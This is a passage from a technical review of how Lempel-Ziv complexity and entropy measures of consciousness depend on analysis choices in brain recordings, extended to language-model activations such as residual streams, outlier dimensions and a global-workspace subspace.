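|---|---|---|
| Normalised global spatial complexity | How evenly variance is spread over spatial patterns | 6 of 6 |
| Geodesic entropy | Spread of path lengths in a network of correlated regions | 5 of 6 |
| Meta-state complexity | LZ of the switching between two brain-wide patterns | 5 of 6 |
| Dynamic conditional correlation entropy | Spread of moment-to-moment correlations between regions | 4 of 6 |
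| Sample entropy, shortest scale | Irregularity of each network's signal | 2 of 6 |
| Temporal LZ | LZ of the regional signals, joined region by region | 2 of 6 |

"Consistent" overstates the results for some of the five measures. Sample entropy held up in no more variations than temporal LZ, which McCulloch and colleagues call inconsistent. In the main pipeline, sample entropy rose with all three drug measures in 7 of 17 brain networks, whereas temporal LZ was not significantly related to the drug level in the blood. But meta-state complexity, also one of the five, was not significantly related to it either.

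Temporal LZ passed all three tests when the researchers removed fewer damaged images than in the main pipeline and when they removed more, but not in the main pipeline itself. This looks more like a borderline effect crossing the significance threshold than a systematic effect of cleaning. A second version of LZ, which reads all regions at one time point before moving to the next, showed no effect in any pipeline. McCulloch and colleagues prefer the first version because the second depends on the arbitrary order of the regions.

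Changing the frequency filter had the clearest effect. When McCulloch and colleagues removed the low-pass filter, short-scale sample entropy fell with psilocybin instead of rising. Dynamic conditional correlation entropy had the strongest relation to the drug in the main pipeline, with correlations of up to 0.78, but without the low-pass filter it fell in 8 of 36 connections within and between networks. A narrower filter eliminated this measure's relation to the drug.

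The choice of signals mattered too. Normalised global spatial complexity and von Neumann entropy use nearly the same formula, but the first is computed from every voxel in the cortex and the second from averages over about a hundred regions. Their values correlated at 0.80 across scans. Yet the voxel version rose with psilocybin in every pipeline, while the regional version showed no effect in the main one. The regional version was also related to the drug in opposite directions on the study's two scanners.

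Most of the measures correlated only weakly with each other. After correction for multiple tests, six pairs had a significant positive correlation. The paper also reports four pairs with a negative correlation, though it lists five. McCulloch and colleagues conclude that "brain entropy" is not a single construct. The weak correlations support this, although short, noisy scans would also weaken correlations between the measures. A 10-minute scan contains about 300 images, and some scans lasted only five minutes.

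The study changed only one part of the main pipeline at a time, so it is not a full multiverse. McCulloch and colleagues tried a second division of the brain into regions, but only with the main denoising pipeline. Most measures therefore had eight pipelines, instead of the 14 they would have had if every denoising pipeline had been run with both divisions. The researchers call for larger studies across the "denoising multiverse". The results do not transfer directly to EEG, because fMRI is far too slow to capture the activity that EEG measures of LZ depend on.

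### Fixing the pipeline in advance

Researchers can also preregister a pipeline, which means committing to it before seeing the results. McCulloch and colleagues preregistered their analyses in August 2022, after they had finished collecting the data in 2021, and later added some measures. A registered report is stricter because reviewers assess the methods before the study begins, and the journal accepts the study in principle whatever the results.

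In *Detecting differences in conscious contents using EEG complexity measures*, Ponce de Leon, Backer and colleagues (2025) chose to run every reasonable pipeline on the same data. They plan to test whether LZ and PCI-ST differ between images and sounds that are meaningful, degraded or pure noise. Participants can recognise some blurred images and distorted words only after seeing or hearing the clear version, so the researchers can compare different experiences of the same stimulus. PCI-ST will use the brain's response to the image or sound instead of to a magnetic pulse.

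In *Can EEG complexity measures discriminate between visual- and auditory-evoked differences in conscious contents?*, Topor (2025) provisionally accepted the plan, pending ethical approval. None of the data existed yet, and Topor had told the researchers that they could not make major changes to the methods after acceptance.

The protocol keeps frequencies from 0.1 to 45 Hz, reduces the sampling rate from 1,024 to 256 Hz and uses an average reference. It sets the LZ threshold at the mean Hilbert amplitude before each stimulus and specifies the program that will count the phrases. Ponce de Leon and colleagues will compute LZ for each channel and average the results, then compute it for whole channels joined end to end and for channels joined time point by time point. They call the last version LZct, but McCulloch and colleagues use that label for the opposite reading order, which joins whole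 regional signals.

This plan prevents the researchers from trying many filters or references and reporting the one that works best. They will still judge by eye which components reflect eye movements and which channels are noisy. They could limit the influence of these judgements by making them without knowing which stimulus belongs to which trial.

Preregistration does not show whether the result depends on the pipeline, so Ponce de Leon and colleagues will also explore a mastoid reference, other time windows and subsets of electrodes. They have not specified statistical models for these comparisons. If a difference appears in the main analysis but not with the mastoid reference, readers will have to decide how much that matters.

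A fixed pipeline can also repeat the same error in every analysis. The protocol analyses the first 400 milliseconds after an image but only the first 350 after a sound, which is about 102 and 90 samples per channel. Its description of LZ doesn't mention normalising for string length. Without normalisation, the longer window alone would produce roughly 10–12% more phrases, which could affect the 5 of 17 hypotheses that compare images with sounds. The threshold could create another difference, because it is set beforehand and a stimulus that evokes a larger response will push more samples above it.

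A preregistered multiverse would address both concerns. Before collecting data, the researchers would list the alternative windows, thresholds, references and normalisations, name one pipeline as the main analysis, and specify how they would test the whole set. In this study, adding just the option of equal windows for images and sounds would show whether a difference between seeing and hearing came from the brain or from 12 extra samples.

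## Which findings in sleep, anaesthesia, psychedelics and brain injury hold up

Laboratories use different pipelines and test different people, so comparing their findings is a rougher version of a multiverse analysis that also includes new samples. A particular setting or an unusual sample is unlikely to explain results that agree, but when results disagree, it is often hard to tell which of the many differences is responsible.

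### Waking and deep sleep

The drop in LZ from waking to deep sleep is the most widely repeated finding. Schartner, Pigorini and colleagues (2017) tested it in *Global and local complexity of intracranial EEG decreases during NREM sleep*, using electrodes inside the brains of ten patients with epilepsy, where muscle noise is much weaker than on the scalp. They computed LZ and two entropy measures, one based on which channels were active together and the other on which channels were synchronised. Early in the night, all three measures fell substantially in all ten patients when the channels came from many brain regions. Channels from a single region showed the same pattern in almost every case.

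Aamodt, Nilsen and colleagues (2023, *EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity varies with sleep stage*) recorded scalp EEG from 27 volunteers who had got up three hours early that day. They computed LZ for each channel in 8-second windows, with a threshold at the median Hilbert amplitude. Patel (2019, *Using long-wear electroencephalography to ascertain the variability of Lempel-Ziv Complexity (LZc) measures*) followed two women at home for several days and computed LZc from 19 channels in 10-second segments. Both studies normalised their scores against a shuffled copy of the data. The table gives the mean scores, with non-REM sleep divided into stages N1 (lightest) to N3 (deepest).

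| State | Aamodt and colleagues | Patel, first woman | Patel, second woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waking | 0.541 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| N1 | 0.544 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| N2 | 0.496 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| N3 | 0.451 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| REM | 0.532 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

Waking scored above N2, and N2 above N3, in every column. Aamodt and colleagues found largely the same pattern when they joined many channels into one string. The order also holds in other species and with other algorithms. *Ketamine and sleep modulate neural complexity dynamics in cats* used the 1978 rule and found higher LZ in waking than in non-REM sleep in every cat, with a large effect in most recorded cortical areas. Abásolo and colleagues had found the same in rats with the 1976 rule.

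The results for light sleep (N1) are less clear. The volunteers' scores were slightly higher in N1 than in waking, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Sleep scorers often find waking and N1 hard to tell apart, and a 30-second stretch of recording can contain both.

The scores themselves do not transfer between laboratories. A cut-off halfway between waking and N3 in Patel's first participant, about 0.60, would classify the average waking score of the 27 volunteers as deep sleep. Even within the volunteers' own data, where the halfway point is 0.496, scores vary between people and between recordings with a combined standard deviation of about 0.035. If they follow a bell curve, a cut-off at that point would misclassify about one recording in ten, before counting any variation within a recording.

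### Time of night and electrode location

In the intracranial recordings, LZ partly recovered in non-REM sleep late in the night. This could reflect a change in experience, since people dream more towards morning, or the weakening of slow waves through the night, which would raise LZ even without dreaming. Abásolo and colleagues found a 12% difference between early and late sleep in rats at equal slow-wave power, which suggests that slow waves are not the whole explanation. Whatever the cause, sampling only the first hours of sleep will show a larger drop in LZ than sampling the whole night.

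Recording location affects some measures more than the LZ results imply. In *Region-specific complexity of the intracranial EEG in the sleeping human brain*, Olejarczyk, Gotman and Frauscher (2022) computed the Higuchi fractal dimension, which describes how jagged a signal is, at 1,772 electrode sites in 38 cortical regions. The values generally rose with wakefulness, but those in temporo-occipital regions did not change between waking and N2. The transverse temporal gyrus, which contains the primary auditory cortex, showed no difference between any two stages, so a patient whose electrodes lay there would seem to contradict the general finding. It is unclear whether LZ would show the same exceptions.

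### REM sleep depends on what it is compared with

The position of REM sleep is less certain. Schartner and colleagues found that intracranial scores in REM sleep were close to those in wakeful rest. The volunteers' scalp scores also showed no significant difference between the two states, though this comparison used only 46 REM epochs of 30 seconds. But in Patel's two participants, REM sleep scored clearly below waking and about the same as N2. In the studies covered by the review *Cognitive Processing and EEG Complexity*, most place REM above non-REM sleep, but some place it between N1 and N2.

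The waking condition may account for part of this. Patel points out that Schartner's group compared REM sleep with quiet rest with the eyes closed, whereas Andrillon and colleagues compared it with a mental task and found slightly lower scores in REM. Patel's own waking condition covered up to 14 hours a day of ordinary life. Höhn and colleagues found that tasks and opening the eyes both raise LZ, so REM sleep is more likely to score lower when the baseline is active. Patel also scored sleep without chin or eye electrodes, which makes REM harder to identify, so some stretches labelled as REM may have been lighter non-REM sleep.

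REM sleep above N3 is therefore a robust result. "REM equals waking" is not, unless the paper says what people were doing while awake.

### Dreaming within a single sleep stage

Sleep stages differ in many ways besides consciousness, including arousal, muscle tone and slow waves. Comparing dreaming with dreamless sleep within one stage removes much of this difference. Aamodt and colleagues repeatedly woke volunteers to ask what had last gone through their minds, and collected 99 usable reports from N2 sleep.

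| Report after waking from N2 | Number | Mean LZ over the back of the head |
|---|---|---|
| Dream with recalled content | 73 | 0.467 |
| Dream, content forgotten | 16 | 0.468 |
| No experience | 10 | 0.461 |

The differences were far from significant (p = 0.79), although with only ten reports of no experience, the study could have missed a modest effect. The standard error implies that the true difference between recalled dreams and no experience probably lies between about −0.01 and 0.025. Waking and N3 differed by 0.090 in the same volunteers, so an effect of dreaming, if there is one, is probably at most around a quarter of that size.

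The group had found one positive result in an earlier experiment, in which volunteers slept in the morning after staying awake all night. LZ over the back of the head was higher when they described their dreams as more perceptual and less thought-like. The new study did not reproduce this (p = 0.94), and it found no relation between LZ and how vivid or diverse the dreams were. The two experiments differed in sleep deprivation, rating scales and the version of LZ, but recomputing the new data with the earlier, multichannel version did not reproduce the effect either. The slope of the power spectrum did no better than LZ.

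Some people may have reported an earlier dream or a brief experience while waking up, and others may have forgotten their dreams. Such errors would make a real difference harder to detect. Still, these results fit an index of sleep depth better than an index of experience.

### Propofol and ketamine anaesthesia

Propofol lowered LZ in the volunteers in the original Schartner study, in the macaques and rats that Medel and colleagues analysed, and in the rats in Brito and colleagues' study. The drop appeared across different recording sites and with both single-channel and joint counts, so its direction is well supported, although the animal samples are tiny.

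The size of the drop is much less consistent. Six of the seven volunteers had a Cohen's d above 0.8. Medel and colleagues report that the difference between states accounted for 6.3% of the variance in LZ, which corresponds to a d of roughly 0.5 if both states contributed the same number of values. In Brito and colleagues' rats, the frontal drop was no longer significant when the analysis excluded frequencies above 55 Hz.

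A fixed cut-off transfers poorly between laboratories even when they share code. Patel used the published LZc algorithm from the propofol study, with the same segment length and the same kind of spatial filter. The two women averaged 0.67 and 0.64 while awake and going about their day, but the propofol volunteers scored at least 0.75 even when unconscious. A cut-off from the propofol study would therefore classify both women as anaesthetised. The montage, the equipment and the amount of movement all differed between the studies, and any of them could have contributed.

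The evidence from ketamine anaesthesia is weaker, because whether LZ fell in rats depended on the upper frequency limit and the normalisation. It is also harder to interpret, because people may have vivid experiences under ketamine, in which case a measure of consciousness should perhaps not fall.

### Psychedelic doses raise spontaneous but not evoked complexity

At lower doses, ketamine alters experience without making people unresponsive. *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses* reports higher signal diversity under ketamine, LSD and psilocybin, even after controlling for changes in the spectrum. The increase was greatest for LZ computed one channel at a time. According to Patel, the rise under psilocybin was small and not significant for LZc, which joins the channels. The psilocybin result therefore depends on the version of LZ, much as it did in the fMRI study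 by McCulloch and colleagues.

Farnes and colleagues (2020), in *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses*, measured the complexity of spontaneous and evoked EEG under a low dose of ketamine. Spontaneous diversity rose, but PCI did not differ significantly from its normal waking level. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* also found that psilocybin raised LZc at rest with the eyes closed, and that it altered the response to the magnetic pulse without changing the complexity of that response.

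Two drugs that act on different receptors gave the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to ketamine. This may be partly because PCI averages out activity unrelated to the pulse, while spontaneous LZ measures that activity. A drug could therefore make ongoing activity more irregular without changing the averaged response. The psilocybin study suggests a related explanation, that brain regions which normally share inputs become more independent of each other. This would make the EEG more varied without making the causal interactions between regions more complex.

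Schartner's group interpreted the rise under psychedelics as a level of consciousness above normal waking, but it seems safer to conclude that these drugs make spontaneous brain signals less predictable. In the ketamine study, spontaneous diversity also differed between eyes open and eyes closed, both with and without the drug, and hardly anyone would say that people become more conscious by opening their eyes. It is less certain that the change in brain signals tracks the experience, because the MEG study found correlations with reported intensity only for some measures and some aspects of the experience.

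### Disorders of consciousness

Differences between patient groups are smaller than those between waking and deep sleep, and the diagnoses themselves are less certain. Sitt and colleagues found rising values but no common threshold in 181 recordings: 75 from unresponsive patients, 68 from minimally conscious patients, 24 from conscious patients and 14 from healthy people. Liu and colleagues found that permutation LZ separated unresponsive from minimally conscious patients better than ordinary LZ did, but they studied only 25 patients.

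Engemann, Raimondo and colleagues (2018), in *Robust EEG-based cross-site and cross-protocol classification of states of consciousness*, tested whether such markers still work at a different hospital. They used 327 recordings from Paris and Liège, 148 from unresponsive patients and 179 from minimally conscious patients. A classifier that combined many EEG markers reached an area under the ROC curve of about 0.77 on patients it had not been trained on. It averaged 0.75 when they varied the number and position of electrodes and the amount of data. When they trained the classifier only on Paris patients, it reached 0.78 on Liège patients.

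Single markers also generalised to new patients, but the combination always did better. The stable result is therefore for the combination and is little evidence about LZ alone. An area under the curve of 0.78 means that the classifier puts about one pair of patients in five in the wrong order. Some of those errors may come from the behavioural diagnosis, which misses patients who are aware but cannot show it.

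The cause of the injury can also affect LZ. A stroke damages one part of the brain, whereas cardiac arrest can starve the whole cortex of oxygen and leave an EEG so weak that amplifier noise raises LZ. An unresponsive patient with an almost flat EEG could therefore score higher than a minimally conscious patient with large slow waves after a head injury. Liu and colleagues found no effect of cause, but they studied only patients with a stroke or traumatic injury. Reporting each cause separately would show whether one type of injury accounts for a group difference. Using both a shuffled and a phase-randomised reference would show how much of that difference comes from the spectrum.

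PCI remains the better candidate for a fixed cut-off, because Casarotto and colleagues set theirs using people who could describe their experience. In *On the relation between complex brain activity and consciousness*, Schartner accepts that spontaneous measures may be less sensitive and specific than PCI, but defends them as quick, easy to compute and applicable to ordinary resting recordings.

### One person over several days

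Most studies record about ten minutes per state and assume that this sample is representative. Patel tested this assumption with recordings covering about 74 waking hours in a 74-year-old woman and 45 hours in a 40-year-old. The older woman had been referred for a neurological examination, which ruled out epilepsy.

The average over a whole waking day ranged from 0.65 to 0.70 in the older woman and from 0.63 to 0.65 in the younger one. Patel reports that the differences between days were statistically significant in both women. Almost any difference would be, because each day has thousands of segments and neighbouring segments resemble each other, so the size of the differences is more useful. The range between days equals a third of the gap between waking and N3 in the older woman and about a tenth of it in the younger.

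Averages over shorter, five-minute stretches varied more. Half of them lay within a band 0.05 or 0.06 wide, but the lowest were 0.19 and 0.27, well below the averages for deep sleep. Patel concludes that LZc may not indicate the level of consciousness, but artefacts seem a likelier explanation for the extreme values. The women walked, ate and talked during the recordings, and the preprocessing removed mains interference but had no separate step for removing movement artefacts. Large artefacts can lower LZc because its threshold is the mean amplitude.

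The practical problem remains, because hospital patients also move, sweat and loosen electrodes. An unresponsive patient's arousal may also really fluctuate over a day, and a ten-minute recording is not enough to distinguish this from noise. Repeated recordings would help, as Sitt and colleagues also suggested. Two participants are too few to establish how much variation is normal.

### The findings side by side

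The last column lists gaps in the studies compared here.

| Finding | Choices varied | What held | What failed | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LZ lower in N3 than in waking | Scalp or intracranial, single or joined channels, 1976 or 1978 rule, species | The order of the states | A shared cut-off | All combinations of settings on one dataset |
| REM close to waking | Laboratory, waking baseline, electrode type | REM above N3 | Equality with waking | Several waking baselines in the same sleepers |
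| LZ higher in dreaming than in dreamless N2 | Single or joined channels | Nothing | The difference itself, and the link to perceptual dreams | A large sample of dreamless awakenings |
| LZ lower under propofol | Species, channels, frequency range, segment length | The direction, in most pipelines | A consistent size and a shared cut-off | A cut-off set in one laboratory and applied in another |
| LZ lower under ketamine anaesthesia | Frequency range, normalisation | A drop when the range reaches 175 Hz | The drop below 55 Hz, with a shuffled reference | Matched dosing of ketamine and propofol |
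| Spontaneous LZ higher at psychedelic doses | Drug, MEG or EEG, single or joined channels | A rise in single-channel LZ, with no rise in evoked complexity | The rise in LZc under psilocybin in MEG | Different cleaning methods for muscle activity |
| EEG separates minimally conscious from unresponsive patients | Hospital, electrodes, amount of data | Moderate separation with combined markers | A common threshold for single measures | A preset LZ cut-off in new patients |
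| LZc stable within a waking person | Day, length of sample | Daily averages, within about 0.05 | Some five-minute averages | More than two people, with artefacts removed |

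## Choosing layers, units and time steps in an artificial network

Researchers can read every internal value of an artificial network exactly, with no skull, reference electrode or muscle noise to affect the signal. This removes several problems that make brain results hard to transfer between laboratories. But researchers still have to choose which values to record, what order to read them in and how to turn them into symbols. Some of these choices are more arbitrary than the corresponding choices for EEG.

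### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A network has layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the products and passes the sum through an activation function. The result is the unit's activation. Two common activation functions are tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

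Most language models are transformers. They process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keep a vector called the residual stream for each token. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. The layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which contains ordinary units like those above. The model predicts the next token from the final vector.

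GPT-2-medium, a small older model, has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers in each residual-stream vector. A passage of 256 tokens therefore produces about 6.3 million numbers in the residual stream alone.

### Translating the pipeline

| Choice for a brain recording | Counterpart in a network |
|---|---|
| Channel | A unit, a direction in activation space (a weighted sum of units) or a learned feature |
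| Time | Successive tokens, successive layers or the steps of a recurrent network |
| Segment length | Number of tokens, layers or steps |
| Threshold | Zero, or the mean or median activation |
| Reference | What to subtract from each activation, such as its average over many texts |
| Artefact removal | Treatment of units with extreme values |
| Repeated trials | Different texts, or different random choices of the next token |

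Learned features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

Tokens are the most obvious substitute for time, but they give short recordings. In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) applied other brain-derived measures to GPT-2-medium and recorded 256 tokens per trial. At that length, the LZ reference value N/log₂ N is 32 phrases, so one phrase more or less changes the score by about 0.03. Short strings also bias the score upward.

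Using layers as time steps is worse in this respect, because 24 layers give a reference of about 5 phrases. Drift is also a problem, because a coordinate that only grows would produce a run of zeros followed by a run of ones. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites evidence that the length of the residual-stream vector grows exponentially from layer to layer. Feed-forward units cannot form a series across layers, because unit 5 in one layer has no particular connection to unit 5 in the next.

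A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so its steps form a natural time axis, but transformers have no equivalent. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe layers and tokens as a transformer's two time dimensions and note that the brain does not separate them so clearly.

Joining all 1,024 coordinates of one layer into a single string, as LZc does with electrodes, makes the string longer but changes what the score means. A typical phrase in a random string of that length has about 18 digits, so it covers less than 2% of the coordinates at one token. The order of the coordinates is also arbitrary, since it depends on how the program numbers them, whereas neighbouring electrodes record neighbouring parts of the brain.

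The best threshold depends on the unit. Zero suits a ReLU unit because it separates tokens where the unit is active from tokens where it is inactive. If the unit is active for 5% of tokens, its entropy rate cannot exceed 0.29 bits per token, and a median threshold would not raise this limit because the median is also zero. Residual-stream coordinates can have a large constant offset. A zero threshold then produces a constant string, so the mean is a better choice.

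### Where the variation comes from

A brain responds a little differently each time it receives the same stimulus, but van Rooyen (2026) points out in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* that a model with fixed weights is a deterministic function of its input. Fifty runs on the same passage would all give the same LZ value (apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware). The standard deviation would be zero, so Cohen's d would be meaningless.

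Researchers therefore have to vary the text or let the network sample each token from its predicted probabilities. Either way, the activations vary because the tokens do, so LZ partly measures how varied the text is. To compare an intact network with a damaged one, researchers should feed both the same text. If each network writes its own, LZ could drop just because the damaged one repeats itself.

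The unit of statistical inference also changes from the participant to the text. Van Rooyen cites simulations by Schütt and colleagues in which both participants and stimuli were samples, but the tests treated only participants as random. Those tests rejected a true null hypothesis up to 60% of the time.

Van Rooyen's simulations show another way that a brain test can fail. The test is used to determine whether responses to a stimulus vary smoothly or fall into two distinct states, and its smooth model assumes that every item has the same threshold. For a language model, the items are concepts, and some may need more clues than others before the response rises. At a given number of clues, some concepts are then above their threshold and others below, which looks like two states. With its original statistical models, the test gave a two-state result for 989 of 12,000 simulated datasets that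 varied smoothly. An adapted version made no such errors and detected 599 of 600 true two-state datasets. However, those two-state datasets were easy cases, and the adapted version's uncertainty intervals were too narrow at half of the smooth settings.

One advantage of determinism is that researchers can subtract an undisturbed run of the network from a disturbed one to get the exact response, instead of averaging many responses to a pulse, as PCI requires.

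### A rotation that changes the entropy

The activations of two units define a point on a plane, with one axis for each unit. Suppose the point is at (2, 1) or (1, 2), chosen at random with equal chance at every token. A threshold of zero always converts both activations to 1, so the entropy rate of the binary signal is 0 bits per token.

Rotating the axes by 45 degrees replaces the two values with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The scaled sum is always 2.12, but the scaled difference is 0.71 or −0.71 at random. With the same zero threshold, the first coordinate is constant and the second is a fair coin flip at each token, so the entropy rate rises from 0 to 1 bit per token, the maximum for one binary channel. The rotation causes this increase even though it is reversible and adds no information.

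| Bits per token | Zero threshold | Mean threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Original axes, both units together | 0 | 1 |
| Rotated axes, both coordinates together | 1 | 1 |
| Original axes, average of the two units | 0 | 1 |
| Rotated axes, average of the two coordinates | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In this example, a mean threshold makes the joint value independent of the axes. The average of the single-channel values, a measure many EEG studies report, still depends on the axes. Changing the EEG reference has a similar effect, since each new channel is a weighted sum of the old ones.

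### When a network's own axes are special

ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rotating the activations before it is applied can change what the network computes, even if the rotation is reversed afterwards. For example, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. This is a good reason to measure feed-forward units along their own axes, even if a single unit responds to several unrelated things.

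The residual stream is different because layers read from it and write to it through weight matrices, which can absorb a rotation. *ARO* (2026) sets out the condition for a common transformer design. Its normalisation step, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation does not change. If we rotate everything the layers write to the stream and undo the rotation wherever they read from it, the model computes exactly the same function, provided we use the same rotation in every layer, the input embeddings and the output. Two models could therefore give identical answers to every text but have different LZ scores.

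The residual stream has no preferred axes before training but acquires them during it, according to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026). *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) attributes this to Adam, a training algorithm whose updates depend on the choice of axes, and also notes that many models multiply each coordinate by its own gain after normalisation. The coordinates therefore have unusual statistics, but these partly reflect how engineers trained the model rather than what it computes.

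The axes also do not correspond between models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, that differed only in their random starting point. Features learned from one copy failed completely on another, but after a single rotation they reconstructed 85–99% of the variance. The paper describes this rotation as random, partly because its size matches what chance would produce. Reordering the axes would produce a difference of nearly the same size, so the match does not rule out special axes within each copy. In either case, measuring coordinate 17 in two models is not equivalent to measuring the same scalp position in two people.

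### Outlier dimensions

A few coordinates of the residual stream have far larger values than the rest. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* reports that these outlier dimensions make the vectors of unrelated tokens point in similar directions, and that their size correlates with how often a token occurred in training.

Suppose 1,023 coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and one outlier has a standard deviation of 100. The outlier accounts for 91% of the variance of the average across all coordinates, so LZ computed on that average would mostly reflect the outlier. If researchers instead binarize each coordinate at its own mean and average the LZ scores, the outlier has only 0.1% of the weight.

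Neither treatment is clearly better. The primer cites evidence that removing outlier dimensions significantly impairs a model's performance, so they do not behave like artefacts, even though an outlier looks like a faulty electrode. Equal weighting is not neutral either, because it gives a coordinate that barely changes as much influence as one the model depends on.

Even identifying outliers requires a threshold. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) flags a coordinate if the overall size of the weights connected to it is more than four standard deviations above the mean, and calls it persistent if this happens in at least three layers. Under such a rule, one extreme value can hide others. If 1,022 coordinates have a size of 1, one has 10 and one has 100, the cut-off is about 13.5, so the rule misses the coordinate of size 10.

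### The information-bottleneck dispute

Researchers who study how networks learn have argued at length about this kind of measurement. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby started the argument with *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). They trained small tanh networks on 4,096 possible inputs and, at each stage of training, estimated the mutual information between the input and each layer, which is how many bits about the input can be learned from the layer's activations. For this estimate, they sorted each activation into one of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1.

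Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that the layers gained information about the correct answer in a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer compression phase. They believed that compression was largely why the networks did not overfit by just memorising their training examples.

Sorting each unit's activations into bins makes the measured mutual information depend on the choice of axes, just as the zero threshold made the result depend on them in the rotation example. They also argued that it should not matter which unit carries what, because mutual information does not change under any reversible transformation, but this is true only of exact mutual information.

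Saxe and colleagues challenged the result in 2018. According to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), they found compression in tanh networks but not in ReLU networks, and concluded that it came from activation functions that flatten out at both ends.

This can happen in a single unit. Suppose it receives eight equally likely inputs, −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and multiplies them by a weight of 1 before applying tanh. The eight activations fall into eight different bins, which gives 3 bits. If training raises the weight to 5, the activations for positive inputs all fall into the top bin and those for negative inputs into the bottom bin, so the estimate drops to 1 bit even though the eight activations still differ. A ReLU unit gives 2 bits at both weights, because it turns the four negative inputs into zero and keeps the positive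 ones distinct. LZ's binarization is coarser, and with a zero threshold it would give 1 bit for both activation functions at both weights.

In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues generalized the objection. In a deterministic tanh network, almost any set of weights gives every input its own activation pattern. The true mutual information for 4,096 equally likely inputs is therefore always 12 bits, and any change measured during training must be an estimation error. With smaller bins, their estimates approached 12 bits.

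Goldfeld and colleagues then made mutual information meaningful by adding a little random noise to every hidden unit. Small amounts of noise barely affected accuracy on handwritten digits (about 50 errors with or without it). In these noisy networks, mutual information sometimes fell during training because the activations for inputs of the same class moved closer together. They concluded that the binned estimates had been tracking this clustering. They also found evidence that compression may not cause good performance on new data.

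Later work left the dispute unresolved. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) fitted the estimation method to the activations and found compression in networks without an activation function that flattens at both ends. Schwartz-Ziv's *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites a study in which ReLU networks compressed only when training included weight decay, which keeps weights small.

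Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, studied quantized networks, whose activations can take only a limited set of values, so they could calculate the mutual information exactly instead of estimating it. The output layer showed compression in every experiment, but compression in hidden layers depended on the activation function. They concluded that binning had not created the original result, although they confirmed that different ways of binning could support or contradict it. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) still described the cause of the compression phase as debated.

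Goldfeld's and Lorenzen's results are compatible. In a quantized network, later layers receive the rounded activations, so two activations that round to the same value have the same effect. When a researcher rounds an ordinary network's activations for analysis, later layers still receive the unrounded numbers. A threshold is therefore easier to defend if it matches a distinction the network uses, as a threshold of zero does for ReLU.

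### All units, random samples or units that matter

Measuring every unit prevents researchers from selecting only those that give the answer they want. But the result then mostly reflects what most units do, which may be routine processing such as tracking grammar.

A random sample of units takes less computation, and repeating the draw shows how much the result depends on which units were drawn. Ugail and Howard took 32 of the 1,024 coordinates from each of four layers. A sample of this size has a 3% chance of including any given outlier. Random sampling does not protect against a poor choice of layers. When they used only their two early layers, a model with some of its attention removed scored higher than the intact one, the reverse of the result for all four layers.

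Researchers could also sample random directions instead of units, which would make the average result independent of the axes. But each direction mixes many units. If those units are active independently and only occasionally, their weighted sum is above its mean about half the time, so its entropy approaches 1 bit whatever the individual units do.

Another option is to measure only the units that affect the output. Researchers can find them by silencing each unit and recording how much the model's predictions change. This excludes information that the network holds but doesn't use, which a correlational method would include. But the selection depends on the task, and silencing a unit can put the network into a state it never normally enters. This method would also select outlier dimensions, since removing them impairs performance. If researchers choose units by their importance for reasoning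 and then find higher complexity during reasoning, the selection may have produced the result. They should choose the units on one set of texts and measure them on another.

### A subspace chosen by a theory

Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for something similar in the company's Claude models. They studied access, meaning whether information is available for report and reasoning, and took no position on subjective experience.

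Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer:

J = average of ∂(final residual stream) / ∂(residual stream at this layer)

The average covers 1,000 texts and the effects on the current token and all later ones. Combining J with the table that converts the final vector into word scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the residual stream along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" now or later. The J-space is the set of vectors that can be made by combining a small number of these directions, typically up to 25.

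When Gurnee and colleagues asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the spider direction became active, although the word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping it for the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. They then obtained representations of such unspoken intermediate ideas without the lens and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside held roughly 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it redirected the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the part outside. The 28% fell to 6% when they prevented the part outside from influencing the J-space.

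Other tasks did not depend on the J-space. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" there, Claude named French as the language of a Spanish passage but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

These results are a good reason not to measure the whole network. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the total variance in activations, so an index based on all units could miss a change confined to the J-space. The theory also narrows the choice of layers, because workspace-like content appeared only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model.

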